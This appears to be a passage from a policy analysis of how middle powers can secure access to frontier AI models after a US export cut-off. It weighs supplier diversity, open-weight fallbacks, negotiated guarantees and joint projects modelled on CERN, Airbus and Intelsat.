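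China showed in 2025 that a state can gain leverage by controlling a supply other countries need. It restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. After Trump and Xi met in October, both governments suspended some of their recent export controls for a year. The threat was effective because many factories would have run short quickly and had few other suppliers.

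Japan had less success against South Korea in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. Using a chokepoint gives the other side a reason to get rid of it, and the chipmakers found other suppliers while the South Korean government paid companies to make more of the materials at home. Japan ended the restrictions in 2023.

The Dutch and South Korean positions fall between these cases. Nobody else makes ASML's most advanced machines, but ASML makes their light sources in San Diego, so the Dutch and American governments could each interrupt production. The American company Micron makes the same type of memory as the South Korean companies, though it couldn't quickly replace their output.

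A threat to retaliate also deters a government only if it considers how its actions will affect the country making the threat. Leicht writes that nobody in Washington had "seriously considered" what the June order would do to allies. Dutch or Korean leverage would therefore probably not have prevented the order, although it might have restored access sooner. Such leverage would be more useful against a deliberate attempt to force an ally into concessions.

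Allies could get more out of this leverage by using it before a crisis, to obtain a notice period or a local copy of the weights.

### Several suppliers and a model at home

In the essay written before the cut-off, Leicht distinguishes three things a supplier could do to an AI importer: raise prices, ration service when compute is short, or cut the importer off. Being able to switch between suppliers protects against high prices. Buying from data centres in several countries makes rationing less likely to affect all of the importer's service at once. Protecting against a cut-off requires more, such as secure computers at home and a fallback developer in a friendly country.

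Adding more American suppliers can't remove the risk of a cut-off, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that in any year each company has a 10 per cent chance of failing a foreign customer for its own reasons, and the US government has a 5 per cent chance of ordering all of them to stop serving that customer. If these events are independent, the chances of a cut-off are as follows.

| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
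|---|---|
| One American | 14.5 per cent |
| Two American | 6 per cent |
| Three American | 5 per cent |
| One American and one Chinese | 2 per cent |

A second American supplier removes most of the risk of relying on one company, but a third adds little because the US government can stop all three. In June a second supplier would have been enough, because the order covered only Anthropic's models. The Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it was still asking for Mythos, according to Axios. ENISA is now testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

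A Chinese supplier would reduce the risk further but would see the customer's data. A government can avoid that by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own chips. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the prices for large clusters given earlier. That is very little for a government, but each installation could serve only a limited number of users, so a health service or tax office would need many installations. The fallback would still be weakest in cyber defence.

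### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining these protections, because no single one is reliable enough. Their strategy has six parts:

- negotiated guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies
- computers at home that can run models for government and essential services
- stored copies of open-weight models as a fallback
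- data centres shared with neighbouring countries
- long-term investment in skilled people
- ordinary cyber security, such as installing updates and protecting passwords

They want important services to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight fallback. They also want organisations to practise switching between these options. A hospital might find during such a test that the replacement model misreads its forms, and could fix the problem in a week if nothing else was going wrong.

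They expect a state to need tens of millions of dollars a year for people who can test and operate models. They also think a poorer country would almost certainly gain more from spending on basic security than on training a model. In the AI-run espionage campaign Anthropic uncovered in 2025, the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

The United States follows some of the same advice, even though five frontier developers are subject to its laws. A national security memorandum from June 2026 tells American agencies to use models from several suppliers, so that they don't depend on one, and to keep operational control of their own systems.

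One of the three objections Woodward and Rogoyski answer is that export controls on AI will fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s, because anyone can copy software. They reply that controls that fail slowly can still shut a country out for months or years of rapid progress. Their reply is convincing for closed models, whose weights few outsiders have, but less so for abilities that open-weight models soon match.

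Another objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make an older model good enough. But the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack in early 2026 as they had eighteen months before. States would be unwise to plan for a plateau, especially since they would lose little by following the strategy if one arrived.

The last objection is that June was an aberration. The reply is that governments are likely to reuse a tool that has worked once. The White House's interference with British testing three months later supports this, although it took the form of a request to companies rather than an export control.

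A state that had followed this advice would have kept its services running through a cut-off like June's, though with somewhat weaker models. It would still have lost the best tools for cyber defence, a loss that only the strategy's negotiated guarantee addresses. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore ask producer countries to keep allied cyber agencies and operators of essential services connected when they restrict a model for everyone else.

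### Joint investment or secured access

In statements collected by The Decoder, European researchers disagreed about how to respond to the cut-off. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also wanted Europe to build capable models, arguing that American ones could disappear at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Fable 5 or Mythos. He recommended contracts for access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

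Röttger and Kutyniok disagree partly about engineering and partly about trust. Röttger's plan depends on the United States fearing European retaliation enough to keep its word. Kutyniok's depends on Europe catching up. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that Europe lacked the necessary data centres and power, and that Mistral had "fallen far behind". Röttger's plan would bring benefits much sooner, and Europe could start on it without giving up research. But if Washington stopped caring about trade threats, Europe would have no frontier model to fall back on.

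Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted Europe to have several providers of its own, because companies might stop publishing open weights. Several providers would protect European customers better than a single champion, but this option would also add the most new developers to the frontier if any of them got there.

### CERN, Airbus and Intelsat

The argument for pooling resources is that no middle power can afford to build frontier AI alone. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) concludes that mid-sized economies probably face "insurmountable barriers" to independent frontier development and, without pooling, would have to choose between dependency and weakness. Earlier joint projects show several ways to share cost and control.

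Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in its council. The United States, a rival in the field, agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's collider after Congress cancelled a giant American one in 1993. Rising costs could push AI developers to collaborate in the same way. But CERN publishes its results and does no military work, whereas a shared frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its weights secret, and its members would want to use them for defence.

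France and West Germany started Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. It gradually replaced several national makers of large airliners with one European company and gave Boeing a much stronger competitor. Its first airliner had American engines, just as a European AI developer would use American chips. Political bargaining over where to do the work caused problems. In 2006, Airbus had to delay its A380 partly because German and French engineers had used incompatible versions of the same design software.

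Intelsat, founded in 1964, gave its members a share in a worldwide satellite network without each building one. At first an American company managed the system and held about 61 per cent of it. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped any member's share of the vote at 40 per cent. The United States also protected Intelsat from competition. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites, Washington agreed to launch them only if they were not used commercially. That condition strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. If one member uses a joint project to hold the others back, the project can therefore encourage the separate efforts it was supposed to prevent.

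### Does pooling reduce the number of developers?

Pooling reduces the number of frontier developers only if several members would otherwise have succeeded alone. Suppose five national programmes each have a 4 per cent chance of reaching the frontier. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 18 per cent, in line with the earlier estimate of one in five, and the expected number of new developers is 0.2. If the five joined forces and had a 40 per cent chance, the expected number would double to 0.4.

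If each national programme instead had a 15 per cent chance, together they would produce 0.75 new developers on average, and the same joint project would reduce that number. Because the national programmes are currently so weak, a serious joint project would probably add a frontier developer rather than replace several. Leicht proposes that the project absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere, but neither company is at the frontier now. The European Future AI Initiative also pools public money, but it is too small to affect the number of frontier developers unless another organisation builds on its discoveries.

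A joint developer might still be safer than the single national developer that would otherwise have succeeded, because its members could watch one another. A lot depends on who controls it. Leicht would keep governments out of the research and let countries outside the core group pay for guaranteed access without getting full voting rights.

Members would also have to guard against being cut off by their partners. A country that hosted most of the data centres could seize them in a crisis, or a majority could deny the model to a member they disagreed with. Giving every member its own copy of the weights would prevent this, but each copy would carry the same risks of theft and misuse as one held by a buyer.

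A project led by the United States could reduce the number of developers further. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of American and allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs together. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The need for these chips gives allies a strong reason to join and makes it hard to start a rival project.

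If the partnership replaced the separate efforts of the five leading American developers, the number of projects would fall from five to one, but power would be far more concentrated. If the developers continued their own efforts alongside it, the number would rise to six. The companies have little reason to give up their lead voluntarily, and Washington has little reason to share control of it. Allies could also still be cut off unless they held usable copies of the weights.

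### Which options would discourage new developers?

Reliable access to another country's frontier models removes a state's security reason for building its own, though not the wish for prestige or profits. Woodward and Rogoyski advise producer countries to study why Europe built Galileo, its alternative to GPS, if they want to avoid similar duplication in AI. Leicht warns American exporters that middle powers may try to build their own models if the terms of access are too poor.

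| Option | In a cut-off like June's | Separate frontier efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Access that Washington can revoke | No protection | Little change, because the reason to build remains |
| Access with notice and usable weights held locally | Service continues, but the model ages | Probably fewer |
| Mutual dependence | Little protection from an accidental cut-off, more from a deliberate one | Fewer if states use it to secure access, more if they use it to protect a new project |
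| Several American suppliers | Enough in June, but not if the government stops them all | Little change |
| Open-weight model at home | Ordinary services continue, with weaker cyber defence | Probably fewer, as long as developers keep publishing good models |
| Joint project of middle powers | Service continues once the project has a good model | Probably one more |
| Joint project led by the United States | Protection only for allies that hold usable weights | Far fewer if it replaces the American companies, one more if it doesn't |
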